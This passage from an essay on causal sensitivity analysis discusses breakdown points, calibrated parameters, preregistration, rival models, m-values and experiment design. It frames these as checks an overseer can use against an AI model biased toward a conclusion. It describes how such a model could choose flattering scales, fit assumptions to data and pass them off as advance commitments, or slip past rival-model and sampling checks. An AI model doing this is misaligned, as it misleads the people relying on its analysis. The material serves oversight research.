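A sensitivity parameter is a number that measures how far an assumption may fail. The share of people harmed is one example, but the same limit can look stricter or more lenient when expressed on another scale.

Masten and Poirier's t gives a second scale. They work with continuous outcomes such as wages, but the calculation carries over to the drug trial, where rank invariance means that the drug harms nobody. Suppose this holds for most patients and may fail for a share t, and that the exempt group has the same recovery rates as everyone else. The drug can harm at most 40% of that group, so it harms at most 0.4t of all patients. The correlation between a patient's two outcomes gives a third scale. "The drug helps fewer than half" then has three breakdown points:

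| Scale | The conclusion holds as long as |
|---|---|
| Share harmed | it is below 30% |
| Share of patients exempt from rank invariance | it is below 75% |
| Correlation between the two outcomes | it is above −0.58 |

All three rows describe the same limit, so a model can make the conclusion look solid by writing that it holds "even if the assumption fails for 70% of patients", or make it look shaky by using the first row.

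Studies without randomisation often use a parameter from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum that limits how much a hidden trait can change the odds of treatment. A value of 1 means hidden traits have no effect on those odds, while 3 means that one of two patients who look alike in the data may have up to three times the other's odds of getting the drug. Bellot uses a related limit, which compares each person's odds with the odds observed in the data. In one example, setting it to 3 narrows the range from 21.5%–46.8% to 25.1%–37.0%, though few readers could say whether 3 is a cautious limit.

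Researchers often compare hidden traits with measured ones. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, make this comparison part of the assumption by limiting the bias from hidden traits to some multiple of the bias that leaving out measured traits would cause. This is easier to understand, but they warn that the choice of comparison leaves the multiple open to abuse.

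Suppose a study adjusts for patients' traits and finds that a drug raises recovery by 10 points. Leaving out age would change the estimate by 1 point, and leaving out the severity of the illness would change it by 8. The model can write either that a hidden trait would have to be ten times as important as age to explain away the effect, or that it would have to be slightly more important than severity. McClean and colleagues also point out that leaving out one trait at a time can mislead when several are similar. If the data contain two measures of severity, leaving out either one changes the estimate little, because the study still adjusts for the other.

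In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025) look for a principled way to choose among eleven parameters that economists and statisticians have proposed for omitted traits. They note that the data can't show which is right. Many of these parameters compare the importance of unmeasured traits with that of measured ones, and a value of 1 is supposed to mean that the two matter equally. Diegert and colleagues imagine that a researcher observes a randomly chosen half of a long list of traits. A sensible parameter should then be close to 1. It should tend to fall below 1 when she observes more than half of the traits, and to rise above 1 when she observes fewer.

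The most popular parameter, which the economist Emily Oster proposed in 2019, fails both tests. When chance splits the traits equally into measured and unmeasured groups, it can settle at any number unless the two groups are unrelated. Yet researchers routinely treat 1 as the cutoff for a robust result. Several other parameters pass both tests, so an overseer still has to choose among them, and she should do so before she knows which conclusion each would favour.

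### Committing before seeing the data

An overseer could ask a model to state its assumptions before it sees the data, much as researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. Without this requirement, a model that has seen both the trial and the records can pick the 10% limit on harm that leaves a single answer. If it has to commit beforehand, it must guess the limit, and its guess may contradict the data.

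Committing to an assumption in advance works only if the model hasn't seen the data, which is hard to guarantee when analysis is so quick. In the experiment with assigned beliefs, an agent took about 15 minutes to fit a hundred specifications. A model with access to the data could do the same, choose an assumption based on the results, and then present it as an advance commitment. If the dataset is public, the results may also have been in the model's training data.

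*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around a similar problem. It considers research in which a language model labels the data, for example by judging which of two food diaries has fewer calories. The researcher can reword the prompt and rerun the model until the labels support her hypothesis. She could then preregister the prompt that worked, and nobody could tell that she had already tried it.

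One proposed solution is to commit to using a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles her procedure using current models, then registers it along with a list of eligible model families and a rule for choosing among new releases. She runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 prompts and settings on 20 models. One task was to find AI-written reviews among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such models were publicly available. The other used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, where the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. They counted a setup as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

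A manipulation that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 with the diaries (72.7%). In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven manipulations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on the first eligible model after it, Grok 4.20. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. A rate of 53 in 100 could easily occur by chance when the true rate is 50%, and only two of the diary results reached the 59% that a conventional test requires. Some of the manipulations may have been lucky results that wouldn't have recurred anyway. When a researcher deliberately registered the setup that looked most promising, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of manipulations.

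A researcher could also secretly register many plans and later show only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and another makes every plan public after a delay. An overseer faces the same problem if she can run many copies of a model, because each copy could commit to a different assumption. She would have to keep a record of every commitment, not only the one attached to the final report.

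A more basic limit is that the protocol stops a model from fitting its assumptions to the data, but a biased model may not need to see the data. In any trial like this one, assuming that the drug harms nobody gives the lowest share of patients helped that the recovery rates permit. A model biased toward a low answer can commit to that assumption before the trial starts. Writing a plan also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The agents studied by Alizadeh and colleagues wrote plans first, but when told to find support for a hypothesis, most of them reached a verdict without quoting any rule from the plan.

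### A rival model

The overseer could ask a second model to argue for different assumptions. Suppose the first assumes the drug harms at most 10% and reports 20% to 30%, and the second assumes it harms at least 30% and reports 50% to 60%. If she believes at least one of them is right, she can use the union, "20% to 30%, or 50% to 60%". If she isn't sure, she should also keep the values in between, because neither model had a reason to argue for 40%.

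Rivals that may assume anything add little to the ladder, because enough of them will always cover the full range of 20% to 60%, which the overseer could have computed without them.

A rival model is more useful when it gives her something she can check. It might find the hospital's records, which the first model left out, or a trial in which a related drug harmed 12% of patients. It might also produce a population that satisfies the first model's assumptions and fits the data but gives an answer outside the reported range, which would prove the range is wrong.

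The closest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who deliberately gave agents opposing beliefs so that they would explore analyses a neutral agent might never try. But their agents didn't respond to each other, and no reader had to choose between them. In theory, competing persuaders can also push each other towards explanations that fit the data too well and from which the reader learns too little. The two models must also disagree. Copies of one model may share a preference, and the overseer would then see two similar ranges and mistake their agreement for evidence.

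### Sampling many analyses

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for spotting a result picked from many analyses. It resembles the p-value, which measures how often a fixed analysis would give a result this extreme if chance had produced different data, but the m-value is calculated by varying the analysis while keeping the data fixed.

Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass a review for serious errors. Then

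m = 2 × min( P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) ).

If reported analyses were typical draws, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05.

This sample is hard to get because researchers rarely record the analyses they discard. Miao and colleagues generate it with AI agents, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they used the 4,392 reviewed specifications from agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none. The whole sample cost about $100.

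They compared it with 897 specifications from 42 human teams that had studied the same question. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, and 1.8% below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had m-values below 0.05. One team had reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which looked overwhelming by the usual standards. The result's m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 66 of the 4,392 specifications gave a result at least as negative.

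The sample also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the 95% confidence interval from a typical analysis.

The m-value depends on which AI system does the sampling. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the sample with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code, and the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. That is reassuring, though two systems can share the same tendencies. The beliefs, prompts and review rules also affect the sample. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only for that reason.

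How common a result is doesn't show whether it is right. Suppose an overseer samples 100 reports on the drug trial, and 80 agents assume that the drug harms nobody, 15 assume that a patient's two outcomes are independent, and 5 add no assumption. The upper ends of their ranges are 20%, 36% and 60%. A model that adds no assumption and honestly reports 20% to 60% gets an m-value of 0.10 for its upper end, while "20%" looks ordinary. How often agents make an assumption isn't evidence for it, just as the frequencies in a simulator weren't evidence about the drug. An overseer can use the m-value to catch a model that searched for a rare result, but not to detect a bias that all the agents share.

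### Replacing assumptions with experiments

Data of a different kind can sometimes replace an assumption. The overseer must then decide which data to pay for. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) gives a method for choosing the experiments that guarantee the greatest narrowing of the range, whatever the results.

In the main example, researchers have only records of people who chose their own treatment. In these records, 20% took the treatment and recovered, 10% took it and didn't recover, 30% recovered without it, and 40% neither took it nor recovered. The researchers can conclude only that the treatment helps between 0% and 60% of them. If they also learn what share would recover if everyone took the treatment, or what share would recover if nobody did, the range can be at most 50 percentage points wide. If they learn both, it can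 be at most 40 points wide.

The 40 is the largest share of people the treatment can harm, made up of the 10% who took it and didn't recover and the 30% who recovered without it. Once both recovery rates are known, the share helped can vary only as much as the share harmed. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had only the records from the drug example, which give a range of 0% to 70%, could know before running a full trial that it would narrow the range to at most 30 points, and the actual trial narrowed it to 20.

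Judging experiments by their worst result can undervalue them. Suppose the hospital already has the trial and is deciding whether to collect the records. If patients' choices were unrelated to how they respond, the range would stay at 20% to 60%, so the guaranteed gain is zero, even though the records in the example cut the range in half. Maringgele and Etesami acknowledge that other criteria could lead to different choices of experiment.

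Another test of the method used a survey of 5,833 Americans to plan research on whether physical activity prevents diabetes. The survey alone puts the average effect of activity on the share of people without diabetes between −44.5 and +41.9 percentage points. A trial that showed how many people would be free of diabetes if everyone were active would narrow this 86-point range by at least 50 points.

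That trial cost two units in their example. For one unit, the best option was to settle what share of people get diabetes because they are active, which would narrow the range by at least 44 points. Nobody can observe that share, so in practice the analyst would assume it is zero, which would put the average effect between +7.4 and +41.9 points. Maringgele and Etesami deliberately allow assumptions among the candidates, with a cost for committing to them. Whoever sets those costs can steer the choice back towards assumptions, because writing down an assumption is always cheaper than running a trial. An overseer who wants data should list assumptions separately.

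The method also needs a causal diagram, which is itself a set of assumptions. Finding the best combination of experiments can take impractically long when there are many candidates, but two quick checks on the diagram help by ruling out 50% to 88% of single experiments on average.

### Comparing the remedies

The table takes a model that wants the hospital to believe that the drug harms nobody.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the model can still try | What the overseer must supply |
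|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Inventing a convenient limit on harm | Describing the drug as one of a safe class | A menu that suits most cases |
| Ladder | Showing only the 20% row | Starting from zero harm, so that every row includes 20% | The scale and the direction |
| Breakdown point | Hiding how much harm would overturn a conclusion | Choosing a conclusion that survives a lot of harm | The conclusion and the scale |
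| Early commitment | Fitting the assumption to the data | Committing to "no harm" in advance | Data the model hasn't seen |
| Rival model | Leaving out evidence unopposed | Relying on a rival with the same preference | A rival that really disagrees, and time to judge |
| Sampled analyses | Passing off a rare result as typical | Using an assumption that most agents make | A varied set of agents |
| New experiments | Keeping an assumption that new data refute | Proposing a cheap assumption instead of a trial | Money, patients and time |

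The remedies work better together, because one can show where another is worth the effort. For the hospital described earlier, treating everyone is worthwhile only if the drug harms fewer than 15% of patients. The trial data are consistent with harm to anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, so the overseer knows that further evidence must settle whether the figure is below 15%. Recording the blood marker in the same trial would settle this, because it would show that the drug harms at least 20% of patients. Treating everyone would then not be worthwhile under any assumption about harm that fits the data.
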